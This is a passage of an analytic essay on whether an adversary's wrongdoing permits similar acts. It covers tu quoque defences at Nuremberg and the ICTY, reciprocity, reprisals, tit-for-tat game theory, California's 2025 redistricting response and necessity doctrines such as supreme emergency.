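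A government normally speaks for its dead, but A's government has disqualified itself. The relatives of the dead can complain in its place, as can A's opposition parties, a neutral country or a court. If A is a dictatorship at war, perhaps nobody at home will dare to, and B's reply to the minister may be the last anyone hears of the matter. B would still have violated the claims of the dead, even if nobody voiced them.

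A further difficulty with treating the similarity as permission is that it applies equally to both sides. If A's raids permitted B's simply by being of the same kind, B's raids would permit A's too, and 3,500 people would be dead without anyone having wronged them. B can avoid this result by pointing out that A bombed first, or by arguing that its own raids will make A stop. But those are claims about reciprocity, reprisal and necessity, and each needs its own defence. From the similarity alone, B can say only that it has behaved no worse than a government it calls criminal.

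### Dönitz at Nuremberg

The best-known legal test of tu quoque is the Allies' trial of Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946. Dönitz had commanded Germany's submarines and, from 1943, its whole navy. One accusation was that his submarines had broken the London Protocol of 1936, which ordinarily forbade a submarine to sink a merchant ship before getting the people aboard to safety.

According to the Robert H. Jackson Center, Karl Dönitz's lawyer at Nuremberg, Otto Kranzbühler, got the judges' permission to send written questions to Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had commanded the American fleet in the Pacific. Nimitz confirmed in his answers that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare there from its first day in the war.

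Kranzbühler used the American navy's conduct as evidence of what the submarine rules meant, since Germany's war against Britain raised the same question of interpretation. He did not argue that both navies were guilty, and Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes him telling the tribunal that the Americans had, in his opinion, acted "strictly in accordance with International Law". In his closing speech, recorded in Harvard Law School's transcript (1946), he added that it would be unjust to make soldiers criminally responsible for legal questions that international conferences had failed to settle.

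The judges partly agreed with the defence. They declined to hold Dönitz guilty for his attacks on British armed merchant ships, which had orders to report submarines and to ram them. But according to their judgment, reproduced on the French history site PHDN, he breached the Protocol by ordering his submarines to sink neutral ships without warning in zones Germany had declared, and by ordering crews not to rescue survivors. Kranzbühler had argued that stopping to rescue people would endanger the submarine. The judges answered that a commander who could not rescue people had to let the ship pass. They did not find it proved that Dönitz had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors, though they thought his ambiguous orders deserved "the strongest censure".

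The judges then cited Nimitz's answers and a British Admiralty order of 8 May 1940 to sink vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway. Because of these and the other facts, they wrote, Dönitz's sentence was "not assessed on the ground of his breaches" of submarine law. He received ten years on two counts.

The Nuremberg judges found that Admiral Dönitz had broken the law, but they declined to punish him for a practice that the British and Americans had also followed. They did not rule that the British and Americans had broken the law too. Citizendium describes this as the only case in which the tribunal accepted a tu quoque defence, but that is an overstatement, because a successful defence would have cleared Dönitz of the charge.

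The judges did not explain why. Perhaps they thought it unfair, or thought that so much contrary practice had cast doubt on the rule. *Between show-trials and Utopia* mentions both readings and prefers the first, because the memoirs of the American judge, Francis Biddle, show that he worried about the tribunal's incoherence. The judgment also supports the first reading, since the judges could not have found a breach if Allied practice had changed the rule.

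An American tribunal made a similar compromise two years later, in the High Command case. Otto Woehler, a German general, had used prisoners of war to build field positions in the combat area. The judges treated the Allies' similar use of German prisoners as a reason for a lighter sentence but not as a defence.

### Ahmići

In April 1993 Bosnian Croat forces attacked the village of Ahmići in central Bosnia and killed more than a hundred of its Muslim inhabitants. Lawyers for some of the accused suggested that Muslim forces had been attacking Croats in the same way. The ICTY (2000), the United Nations tribunal for crimes in the former Yugoslavia, rejected this defence "in the strongest possible terms" in its *Kupreškić* judgment.

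The judges said first that the defence had no precedent. Courts had universally rejected it after the Second World War, and the High Command tribunal had ruled that nobody clears himself of a crime by showing that someone else committed a similar one, "either before or after". The judges did not mention Dönitz's case at this point, but it is compatible with that ruling because the plea affected only his sentence.

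The judges' second objection was that tu quoque wrongly treats humanitarian law, the rules that protect people in war, as an exchange between two sides. Commercial treaties may work this way, since each state joins for its own benefit, but states gradually came to see the humanitarian rules as protecting individuals "qua human beings". The parties to the Geneva Conventions of 1949 promised to respect them "in all circumstances", and no state can release itself or another from liability for grave breaches. The judges also held that each state owes these duties to the international community as a whole, and compared the move away from reciprocity to Kant's idea that one must do one's duty whether or not others do theirs.

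The same reasoning protects the girl in A's town. If the rule against massacring villagers protects the villagers, their enemies owe it to them to comply, and the crimes of other Muslims cannot cancel that duty. The judges described only "the bulk" of humanitarian law as unconditional, which leaves open how many of its rules depend on mutual compliance.

According to the ICTY's summary (2000), the judges convicted five of the six accused and sentenced them to between six and twenty-five years. In 2001, appeals judges overturned three of the convictions because of problems with the evidence, so the case is weak authority on who attacked Ahmići, though it is strong authority on tu quoque.

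### Vergès and Klaus Barbie

The French lawyer Jacques Vergès made tu quoque ("you too") a courtroom strategy in the 1950s while defending members of the FLN, the Algerian independence movement. In *The Technique of the Political Trial* (1968), he distinguishes defendants who accept the judges' values, and can therefore explain themselves to the judges, from those who reject the court's legitimacy, whose trials he calls trials of "rupture".

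In 1987 Vergès used the strategy to defend Klaus Barbie, the former Gestapo chief of Lyon. France had charged Barbie with crimes against humanity, including the deportation of 44 Jewish children from the village of Izieu to Auschwitz, where they all died. The Los Angeles Times' *Can't Single Barbie Out, Defense Argues* (1987) describes the first day of the defence's summing-up. Vergès and his two colleagues barely argued that Barbie was innocent, except to insist that he had broken no German or Vichy French law of the time. They spoke instead about French killings in Algeria and colonial Africa, the massacre of Palestinians at Sabra and Chatila in Lebanon, and the oppression of black people in Soweto. One colleague, Nabil Bouaita, said he saw no difference "between a crematorium and an incendiary bomb".

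In the Algerian trials, the silencing reply had some force. France was trying people such as Djamila Bouhired, who said that French soldiers had tortured her, so the state prosecuting her was also the alleged wrongdoer. Barbie, by contrast, was not a victim of France's conduct in Algeria. Several of his lawyers' examples concerned Israel and South Africa, which were not prosecuting him, and the relatives of murdered Jews who had joined the case had not governed any colony.

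Vergès also undermined his own defence of Barbie. "We share the grief over the children of Izieu," he told the court, before asking it to remember Algerian children as well. Anyone who accepts that all these children matter equally has a reason to prosecute those who killed the Algerian children, but no reason to acquit Barbie. The court convicted Barbie and sentenced him to life in prison. Solicitors Journal's *A once powerful weapon* concludes that Vergès's attack on the prosecutors "convinced few".

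### What unequal enforcement and common practice can show

Vergès nevertheless had a fair complaint. France had given its own forces an amnesty for what they did in Algeria. In 1985 its highest criminal court defined crimes against humanity as acts in the name of a state pursuing "ideological supremacy", which fitted Nazi Germany far better than colonial France. Worse, Soviet prosecutors at Nuremberg charged Germans with murdering thousands of Polish prisoners at Katyn, a crime the Soviet secret police had committed. The judges left Katyn out of their verdict, but no court tried the Soviet killers.

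Suppose five officers on each side of a war order their men to shoot prisoners, and the victors try only the five who lost. Those five are guilty, but their punishment is still unfair because five others did the same and were not tried. It also deters poorly, since officers mainly learn not to lose. The court could treat both sides equally by releasing the five, but then no victim's family would see anyone punished. Prosecuting all ten would be fairer, though victors rarely agree to it. When neither option is acceptable, a court can do what the Nuremberg judges did for Dönitz and leave the shared offence out of the sentence. That is easier to accept when the offence is breaking a disputed rule of naval warfare than when it is deporting children to Auschwitz.

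Unequal enforcement gives a defendant a complaint against the prosecutor, and sometimes a claim to a lighter sentence, but it doesn't give an officer permission to commit the crime. An officer may be right that the enemy's officers will never stand trial, but this doesn't justify shooting prisoners, because they aren't responsible for whom the courts try.

Kranzbühler's use of American practice is a better argument because it doesn't depend on hypocrisy. States make much of international law by what they do in the belief that the law allows or requires it. If every navy with submarines fights in a certain way, including the navies whose governments wrote the rules, this is some evidence that the rules never forbade it or have lapsed. Conventions outside the law also depend on practice. A poker player who bluffs doesn't wrong opponents who expect bluffing and do it themselves. Much the same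 may be true of two secret services that routinely lie to each other.

Common practice is weaker evidence when the people who follow it hide or deny it. Nimitz told the tribunal what his submarines had done, but governments that torture prisoners usually deny it. The International Court of Justice made the related point in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) that a state confirms a rule when it defends an apparent breach by claiming an exception. The *Kupreškić* judges went further, saying that states' shared conviction can establish a humanitarian rule even where their practice is scant or inconsistent. That would leave an argument like Kranzbühler's with little force in this area of law. Their approach is controversial because it lets judges discount what states actually do.

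A shared practice also changes only what its participants owe one another. The poker player may not bluff a passer-by out of his savings, and Liz Gold had never agreed to be lied to by spies. Even if the German, British and American navies had all accepted sinking without warning, their agreement could at most have changed what they owed one another's sailors. Dönitz's order also covered neutral ships, and a Swedish merchant crew had no part in any such agreement.

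## Whether the adversary's breach releases the other side from the rule

Country B, whose towns A bombed first, can argue that A's breach released B from the rule against bombing towns. This *reciprocity* argument is better than "you too".

1. Some rules bind each side only as long as the other side keeps them.
2. The rule in question is one of these.
3. The adversary has broken it.
4. So the rule no longer binds the actor.

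The usual reason for the first premise is that anyone who keeps such a rule while others break it becomes easy to exploit. A country that scraps its missiles under a treaty while its neighbour secretly builds more is worse off than if neither had signed. Most of the difficulty is in the second premise, because people who cite an enemy's breach rarely ask what kind of rule the enemy broke.

### Bound in conscience and bound in act

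The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes gave the classic version of the argument in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651). His "laws of nature" are rules that people must follow to live in peace, such as keeping agreements and pardoning offenders who repent. These laws always bind in conscience (*in foro interno*), so everyone must sincerely want them to take effect and try to bring that about. They do not always bind in act (*in foro externo*), because they exist to preserve life, and someone who kept all his promises where nobody else did would "make himself a prey to others" and ruin himself.

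This permission comes from the danger, not from the breach. If an enemy starts torturing prisoners, a country that keeps treating its own prisoners decently does not usually ruin itself, so the argument about prey does not release it from the rule. The duty to act on the laws also returns once it is safe to do so. Hobbes thinks that a person who has "sufficient security" that others will keep the laws, and still breaks them, is seeking war. And since the laws bind in conscience at all times, a government that welcomes the enemy's breach as a chance to do what it always wanted is already at fault.

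Hobbes also says that people can't break an agreement because the other side is untrustworthy if they knew that when they made it. Any fault serious enough to cancel an agreement, he argues, should have been enough to prevent it. In the previous chapter, he says that fear that the other side will cheat voids an agreement only if something new has happened since it was made, such as a sign that the other side won't perform. So a government that signs an arms treaty with a notorious cheat can't leave because of his reputation, only because of evidence that he is cheating on this treaty.

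The argument helps less with bystanders. Where no common power enforces agreements, Hobbes thinks that "every man has right to everything" and that no action can be unjust. He does condemn cruelty that serves no purpose, but he can't say that a useful killing wrongs the child who dies. Critics of the traditional laws of war find a similar fault in them. *A Defense of the Traditional War Convention* (Benbaji, 2008) says these critics regard the laws as a Hobbesian right of self-defence with some chivalry added.

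### Duties that exist only through a convention

In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), the American philosopher George Mavrodes drew the distinction that the second premise depends on. Some duties are *convention-dependent*, which means they exist only because people share a practice. A British driver has a duty to keep left because other British drivers do, and if they all moved to the right, keeping left would be reckless. But his duty not to run people over for fun doesn't depend on how anyone else drives.

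Mavrodes argued that the immunity of noncombatants depends on convention. He asks the reader to imagine countries that settle their disputes by single combat between two champions. This would be far better than war, but a country that sent one champion to meet an invading army would lose, so no country has a duty to do it alone. On his account, sparing noncombatants is a more modest convention of the same sort. It reduces the killing, and it creates a duty once the warring sides actually follow it. No one polices war the way police enforce traffic laws, so a side that keeps to a gentler convention by itself may suffer badly for it.

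If he is right, A's raids could release B. But if two peoples who had never heard of noncombatant immunity were at war and one burned down a nursery, the children would seem to have been wronged even though nobody had broken a convention. It is more plausible that conventions add to a claim people already have. They settle, for instance, whether a munitions worker counts as a civilian and how much warning a town should get before an attack.

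White flags illustrate this mixed view. A white flag signals surrender only because people agree that it does. If the enemy keeps using white flags to lure soldiers into ambushes, the soldiers may reasonably stop trusting the flag and make anyone who carries one lie down at a distance. But they would still wrong a man by shooting him when they know he is surrendering.

*War by Agreement* (2019), by Benbaji and Daniel Statman, presents the laws of war as a morally binding contract between states that replaces the moral rules that would otherwise apply. Burri (2022), in *If You Care About a Rule, Why Weaken Its Enforcement Dimension?*, replies that the contract also forbids starting wars. If we take the contract idea seriously, she argues, its rules on how to fight have moral force only when whoever broke that ban was not to blame for doing so. Against a deliberate aggressor, the contract would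 lapse, and the aggressor's civilians would have only the claims they had before states agreed to it.

The law of treaties makes a distinction much like the one between the two kinds of duty. Under article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a serious breach by one state can entitle another to suspend or end a treaty. The article exempts provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect "the human person". So if A breaks a trade treaty, B may withdraw the low tariffs it promised A's exporters, but A's mistreatment of prisoners doesn't entitle B to mistreat the prisoners it holds.

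### When every competitor does it

In business, a firm that keeps a rule its competitors break may go bankrupt. In 1991 the ethicist Ronald Green proposed five conditions under which a firm has a *prima facie* moral justification for joining a widespread but undesirable practice, meaning that other considerations can outweigh it. Any test of this kind has to cover what the firm would lose by refusing, whom it would harm by joining in, whether its refusal would help end the practice, and whether it could stay in business some other way.

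Suppose a country taxes profits at 30 per cent, but its tax inspectors assume that every firm declares only half its profit, so they double the declared figure. A firm that declares its full profit of £100,000 will pay £60,000, twice what it owes. If it declares £50,000, it will pay the correct £30,000. The false declaration costs the treasury nothing and deceives nobody, since the inspectors expect it. Perhaps the firm should campaign for a more sensible system, but paying double every year would not bring one about.

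Suppose ten factories stand on a river, and nine of them dump untreated waste in it. The tenth will lose its customers if it pays to treat its own waste. It faces the same kind of pressure as the taxpayer, and refusing to dump might do just as little to change what the others do. But if it dumps its waste untreated, it will make people downstream ill, and those people have not undercut it or broken any agreement with it.

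*Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991), a reply to Green, points out that people don't usually accept the plea that everybody does it as a justification for an otherwise immoral act, and that parents reject it when their children try it. The two examples suggest that the parents are right. The false tax declaration is justified because the inspectors already allow for understatement and the firm would otherwise pay twice what it owes, not because many firms understate their profits. Common practice can create facts like these, but where it doesn't, as in the river example, it does not help to justify the act.

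### The murderer at the door

In a 1797 essay, Immanuel Kant notoriously held that you may not lie to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether his intended victim is inside. In *The Right to Lie*, Korsgaard (1986) argues that Kant's own theory permits the lie because of what the murderer is doing to you.

Kant's Formula of Universal Law forbids acting on a principle that could not be a law for everyone. On Korsgaard's reading, a method fails this test if it would stop working once everyone used it for the same purpose. False promises to repay a loan fail, because nobody would lend money if all borrowers made them. But a murderer who asks questions at the door normally hides his purpose and assumes you haven't guessed it, so he would believe your lie even if everyone lied to murderers. By deceiving you he has put himself in "a morally unprotected position". If he announces what he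 intends to do, this argument no longer works, and Korsgaard thinks you may only refuse to answer, unless he forces an answer out of you.

Kant's Formula of Humanity is stricter. It requires us to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. This rules out every lie, because a deception only works on someone who doesn't know what is going on and so can't agree to it. Korsgaard reconciles the two formulas in a two-level theory, modelled on a distinction in Rawls. In ordinary life people must live up to the Formula of Humanity. When living up to it would make them "a tool of evil", they may treat it instead as a goal to work towards. The Formula of Universal Law applies even then, so people may do only what others in the same circumstances could also do.

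She writes that we may resist liars and people who use force "because of their methods, not because of their purposes", so the murderer's wicked aim plays no part in making the lie permissible. She accepts an odd consequence. If a philanthropist pretends to be conducting a survey to find people who deserve his money, and you know what he is doing, her argument can't show that lying to him would be wrong. She still thinks the best response is to tell him that you have seen through him. In the murderer's case you have strong reasons to use the permission, because you should help the victim and you owe it to yourself not to let your honesty serve a murder.

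The lie is permissible to counter the murderer's deception in progress, but that doesn't permit you to deceive his sister, who hasn't tried to deceive you, or to cheat him when he buys your car ten years later. Once the threat has gone, the duty to be straightforward applies in full again. Even while the threat lasts, the ideal helps to identify the least objectionable way to resist.

Korsgaard compares this with Kant's laws of war, under which peace remains a long-term goal even while states are fighting. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant rules out methods that would destroy the trust a later peace depends on, such as using assassins and poisoners. A government that lied to its enemy on every subject would therefore violate the second level of the theory, even if each lie was a response to one of the enemy's.

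*Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes the first step and argues that the Formula of Universal Law, too, forbids all lying. If so, that formula can't supply the permission that the two-level theory needs. Lying to a liar might still be self-defence, and Korsgaard notes that Kant called such a lie "a weapon of defense" in his lectures.

### Reprisals and countermeasures

International law allows a state to respond to a breach while still treating the rule as binding. In peacetime, a wronged state may take *countermeasures*, temporarily withholding something it owes the wrongdoer. In war, the equivalent is a *reprisal*, an otherwise unlawful act done in response to an unlawful act and meant to make the other side stop breaking the law. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules on countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility (2001). The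 articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. The rules on reprisals come mostly from custom and the Geneva Conventions.

| Condition | Countermeasures in peacetime | Reprisals in war |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To make the wrongdoing state comply, not to punish it | To make the enemy obey the laws of war, not to take revenge |
| Warning | The state must demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may first take urgent steps to protect its rights | The state must normally warn the enemy and try other means first |
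| Proportion | The measure must be commensurate with the injury | The act must be proportionate to the enemy's violation |
| End | The state must stop when the wrongdoer complies, and should choose measures it can reverse | The state must stop when the enemy complies |
| Protected persons | Article 50 protects people's fundamental human rights | The Geneva Conventions protect the wounded, the sick, the shipwrecked, prisoners, and civilians in the enemy's hands |

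Under Article 50, a state taking countermeasures may not threaten or use force, violate fundamental human rights, or disregard humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals. It also may not break a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no state can exempt itself. It must still respect the inviolability of diplomats and embassies, and keep using any procedure the two states have for settling the dispute. If state A unlawfully shuts out state B's goods, B may suspend tariff concessions it owes A, but it may not lock up A's tourists or search A's embassy.

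B's raids on A's towns are a harder legal case, because the people they hit are not under B's control. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) forbids reprisals against any civilians, but the United States has not ratified it. Britain ratified it in 1998 but reserved a right to answer serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians with measures that the Protocol would otherwise forbid. The *Kupreškić* judges held that customary law prohibits such reprisals even for states outside the Protocol, but that holding remains controversial.

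An arbitration about colonial Africa shows why the conditions matter. In October 1914, while Portugal was still neutral in the First World War, a German party crossed from South West Africa into Portuguese Angola. After a misunderstanding made worse by a poor interpreter, Portuguese soldiers killed three of the Germans at the fort of Naulilaa. German forces retaliated by attacking several Portuguese posts. In 1928 the arbitrators held Germany responsible. They found that Portugal had not broken international law, that Germany had not asked for redress before attacking, and that the attacks were out of all proportion to the incident.

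### Tit for tat, and what one mistake costs

The *prisoner's dilemma*, a standard model in game theory, shows why retaliation can preserve a rule and why mistakes like the one at Naulilaa are so damaging. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing what the other will choose. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, he gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting, because he gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Yet if both defect, each gets 1 point when they could have had 3.

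Repeating the game can change this. Suppose your opponent plays *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying your previous move. If you defect once and then go back to cooperating, you get 5 points instead of 3 in that round. In the next round he retaliates, and you get 0 instead of 3. If the probability of another round is *w*, you gain 2 points now and lose an expected 3*w* later, so a single defection has no expected net gain as long as *w* is at least two-thirds.

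Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited experts to submit computer programs for two tournaments of the repeated game. Tit for tat, which the mathematician Anatol Rapoport entered, won both, although the entrants in the second knew the results of the first. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod explains that the program never defected first, retaliated at once, forgave as soon as the other player cooperated again, and was easy for opponents to understand.

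Tit for tat can't score more than its opponent in any individual match. Over 200 rounds against a program that always defects, it loses 199 to 204. But two tit-for-tat players get 600 points each, while two permanent defectors get 200 each. So if each program plays one match against each kind of opponent, tit for tat totals 799 points and the defector 404. Tit for tat's lead depends on meeting enough opponents that cooperate.

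The players in these tournaments always saw each other's moves correctly. Suppose instead that two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating, and in round 10 B mistakes A's cooperation for a defection. In round 11 B retaliates while A cooperates. In round 12 A retaliates, while B cooperates again because A cooperated in round 11. They keep taking turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. A second mistake may end the feud or leave both defecting. If mistakes keep occurring, even rarely, the long-run average falls to 2.25, which is what the players would get by tossing coins, even though each defects only in response to what he believes is the other's breach.

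*Generous tit for tat* deals with this by sometimes ignoring a defection. In *Tit for Tat in Heterogeneous Populations* (1992), the mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund calculated how often a player can forgive defections without inviting exploitation. Let *q* be the probability that he forgives a defection. In a long game, an opponent who defects once still gains 2 points, but the expected loss from retaliation is now 3(1 − *q*). Defection stays unprofitable only if 3(1 − *q*) is at least 2, so *q* can be at most one-third. If both players forgive one defection in three, a single misunderstanding leads on average to two retaliations instead of an endless series.

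The one-third figure comes from these particular payoffs, and a government doesn't know its payoffs so precisely. The right amount of forgiveness also depends on the opponents. Axelrod found that a program that retaliates only after two defections in a row would have won his first tournament, but when someone entered it in the second, it finished well down the list because other programs took advantage of it. The model also counts only the players' points, so when B's government "defects" by bombing A's towns, the table leaves out the people who die.

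### How states at war have responded to each other

The political scientist James Morrow tested whether real armies behave this way. For *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), he examined the wars between states in the twentieth century up to the Gulf War of 1991. He rated how well each side complied with the rules on matters such as prisoners, civilians, aerial bombing and chemical weapons. He then tested whether one side's compliance predicted the other's, and whether ratifying the relevant treaties made a difference.

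Compliance tended to be mutual, especially when both sides had ratified the treaty. Democracies were more likely to comply with treaties they had ratified, but Morrow found no similar effect for other governments. States kept the rules on chemical weapons better than those on civilians. He argues that this is because a government decides whether to use gas, while any soldier with a rifle can kill a civilian without orders, so the other side can't easily tell a policy from an individual crime. Tit for tat runs into the same problem of mistaken signals.

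The study is good evidence that reciprocity affects how wars are fought, but weaker evidence that retaliation improves conduct. Two armies may behave equally badly because each is retaliating against the other, or because they hate each other and both expect a war of extermination. Reciprocity spreads atrocities as well as restraint. States usually answer violations with violations, but this does not show that they are permitted to.

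### California's answer to Texas

American states normally redraw their House of Representatives districts once a decade, after the census. In the half-century before 2025, only two states had redrawn them mid-decade for party advantage. In the summer of 2025, Texas Republicans did so at President Trump's request. They held 25 of the state's 38 seats and drew the new map to win 30. Nationally, their party had won the House by only 220 seats to 215.

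*Gerrymandering* means redrawing an electoral map to favour one party. California could not easily gerrymander in response, because its voters had given an independent commission the power to draw the map. On 11 August 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote to Trump that California would hold off if other states called off their redistricting plans, a conditional offer much like some AI companies' safety commitments. Two days later he said the deadline had passed. The Democratic legislature then drafted Proposition 50 to replace the commission's map with one that targeted five of California's nine Republican seats. On 4 November, 64.4 per cent of voters approved it.

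Supporters argued that if Texas took five seats by gerrymandering and California kept its fair map, Republicans might hold the House because Democrats alone had followed the better rule. They added that the voters themselves would decide, and that the commission would return after the 2030 census. Opponents replied that two wrongs don't make a right. Arnold Schwarzenegger, who had campaigned for the commission as governor, objected that Californians should not become like Trump to fight him.

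The custom of redrawing maps only after a census is plausibly a convention-dependent rule. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that federal courts can't stop partisan gerrymandering, so each party's restraint depended largely on the other's. Voters' claim to a fair chance of representation is different, because the Californians who lost by their state's response to Texas had not committed the breach. California's new map puts Republicans around Redding, in the north of the state, in the same district as liberal Marin County, just outside San Francisco. About 38 per cent of California voters chose Trump in 2024, and the map was designed to leave his party with about four of the state's 52 seats, or 8 per cent.

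Defenders can reply that everyone also has an interest in a fairly elected House, and that five seats in California cancel out five in Texas. They do cancel out in the national total, but a Democrat in Texas is still without her representative, and a Republican in Redding now loses one too. These losses are far milder than those of B's bombing victims, since everyone still has a vote. A person might reasonably accept them for a fair national result, though the people who drew the map did not have to accept such a loss themselves.

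Proposition 50 would meet some of the conditions for a countermeasure, if those conditions applied to American states. Newsom gave a warning, though a very short one, and the five seats he targeted matched the five targeted in Texas. But a countermeasure must end once the other side complies, and California will use its new map until 2030 even if Texas restores its old one. An early draft would have brought the map into force only if Texas or another state went ahead with redistricting, but the legislature dropped that clause once Texas acted.

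The threat did not stop other Republican states either. Missouri and North Carolina each passed a map aimed at one more Republican seat while Proposition 50 was already headed for the ballot. Indiana's Republican-controlled Senate did reject a new map on 11 December, despite pressure from Trump. In April 2026 Virginia voters approved a Democratic plan aimed at four seats, but the state's supreme court struck it down. Florida, Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama then adopted new Republican maps. The United States Supreme Court had just weakened the Voting Rights Act's limits on such maps in *Louisiana v. Callais*, so these states were not simply answering California.

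By September 2026, the new maps, excluding Missouri's, which was still being challenged in court, were meant to give Republicans fifteen extra seats and Democrats six. These totals include Ohio and Utah, which were legally required to redraw their maps. Without California, the Democratic figure would have been one. So Proposition 50 probably reduced the Democrats' disadvantage, but it did not restore the old custom. One reason may be that the retaliation hurt people other than those who had broken the custom. In the prisoner's dilemma, the player who defects suffers for it in the next round, but the legislators who redrew Missouri's map lost nothing when California redrew Redding's district.

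## Whether necessity permits what would otherwise be wrong

A government whose enemy has broken no rule can still plead necessity. The plea succeeds only if all of these conditions hold.

1. *Gravity*: a grave harm will happen unless someone prevents it.
2. *Nearness*: the harm is so close that waiting would mean losing the chance to prevent it.
3. *Effectiveness*: the act would in fact prevent the harm, or is likely enough to.
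4. *Last resort*: no milder means would do.
5. *Proportion*: the act does less harm than it prevents.

None of these conditions refers to the adversary's methods. An engineer may have to flood a farm to save a town from a rising river, and in that case there is no adversary at all. An enemy's conduct matters only as evidence, for example of how grave the danger is or whether negotiation would work. That evidence may support a method quite unlike the enemy's. A country whose enemy uses poison gas needs gas masks, and it may need to destroy the enemy's gas shells. It needs gas of its own only if nothing else would stop the attacks.

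### How two legal codes state the conditions

Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) covers pleas of necessity by states that break an international obligation. The commission explains that necessity, unlike self-defence or countermeasures, is "not dependent on the prior conduct of the injured State". The American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for US state legislatures which the institute first adopted in 1962, contains a similar "choice of evils" defence for individuals accused of crimes.

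| | Article 25, for states | Model Penal Code, for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | A grave peril to an essential interest | A harm or evil to oneself or someone else |
| Nearness | The peril must be imminent | No such condition |
| Alternatives | The act must be the only way, even if lawful ways would cost more | The person must believe that the act is necessary |
| Cost | The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community | The harm avoided must be greater than the harm the law aims to prevent |
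| Own fault | A state that contributed to the emergency cannot plead it | A person who carelessly caused or misjudged the emergency can still be guilty of a crime of carelessness |
| Exclusions | Peremptory norms, such as the bans on genocide and torture | Choices that the legislature has already settled |

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall and spilled large amounts of oil. After other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no other government protested. Hungary later argued that necessity justified abandoning a dam project it had agreed with Czechoslovakia. In 1997 the International Court of Justice accepted that necessity can excuse a breach, but it rejected Hungary's argument because it was not convinced that Hungary had no other way to deal with the dangers, and it found that Hungary had helped cause the situation.

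The codes differ most on how soon the harm must be expected. The *Choice of evils* section of the Hawaii Revised Statutes follows the Model Penal Code closely but adds that the harm must be "imminent". The argument for omitting the word is that imminence matters mainly as a sign that no milder means remain. If a kidnapper plans to kill his hostage in a month, and her only chance to escape is to steal a stranger's car today, it would be absurd to make her wait. The International Court of Justice took a similar view when it said that a distant peril can count as imminent once it is certain to happen.

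Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* documents that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence. *Necessity defence*, an entry in the International Committee of the Red Cross's legal casebook, explains that humanitarian law allows the defence in war only where a rule expressly provides for it, because the rules are already meant for emergencies. A general therefore can't use article 25 to defend an attack on civilians.

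### A raid that looks necessary

Suppose a militia is about to fire rockets at a town, and the government expects the attack to kill 300 people. The air force believes the rockets are under an apartment block and that bombing it would kill 40 residents. Officials describe the choice as 300 deaths or 40, so the raid seems to save 260 lives.

But there is only a 60 per cent chance that the rockets are under this block. Even if they are, there is only a 50 per cent chance that the militia has no others. The raid's chance of success is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. On average it would save 0.3 × 300 = 90 people and kill 40, a net gain of 50.

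Moving the townspeople into shelters would cut the expected deaths from 300 to 60 without killing anyone. The raid would then save only 0.3 × 60 = 18 lives on average and still kill 40 residents, an expected net loss of 22 lives.

Let *H* be the harm that remains after the best milder means, *p* the chance that the harsh act prevents it, and *C* the harm the act does. The condition of proportion requires at least that *pH* exceed *C*. In this case, *p* must be above two-thirds. Most deontologists would ask for much more, since the 40 residents are third parties.

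Under the formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a million deaths counts as saving 1,000 lives, so an official who can imagine a big enough disaster can use it to defend almost anything. The International Law Commission guards against this by requiring that the peril be "objectively established and not merely apprehended as possible", though it accepts some uncertainty about the future. This requirement may also prevent a state from pleading necessity when the danger of catastrophe is real but small.

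### Supreme emergency

The best-known attempt to apply necessity to war is the doctrine of *supreme emergency*, which Walzer (1977) sets out in *Just and Unjust Wars*, using a phrase from Winston Churchill. Walzer thinks that armies may not deliberately attack civilians, even to avoid defeat, unless the danger is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind". A country that would lose only a province or some money does not meet the second condition, even if defeat is imminent. Nazism did meet it, because defeat would have meant enslavement and mass murder.

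Walzer thinks Britain met both tests from the defeat of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942. German armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was the only British force that could attack Germany. Its planes could fly effectively only at night, when they could not reliably hit anything smaller than a fairly large city. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes attacked their target, and that a third of those, or about 22 per cent of the whole force, dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer describes the decision to bomb cities as a wager of a definite crime, the killing of innocent people, against the "immeasurable evil" of a Nazi victory. He thinks Britain's leaders had to make that wager, provided they had looked hard for alternatives.

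The justification for bombing cities ended when alternatives appeared. In July 1942 Churchill wrote that Germany's losses in Russia and America's entry into the war had opened other possibilities. He kept bombing cities, and the great majority of the German civilians killed in these raids died after Britain's emergency had passed. Officials now argued that the bombing would end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. Walzer answers that this is a claim about advantage, not necessity. He judges Britain's mining of neutral Norway's waters in April 1940 the same way. Britain violated an innocent country's rights in order to win the war faster, at a time when nobody in London expected to lose.

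Walzer gives no weight to Germany's bombing of British cities. "Reprisal was a bad argument; revenge was a worse one", he writes. He cites a 1941 opinion poll in which about three-quarters of people in some barely bombed rural areas of northern England wanted reprisal raids, compared with only 45 per cent in central London.

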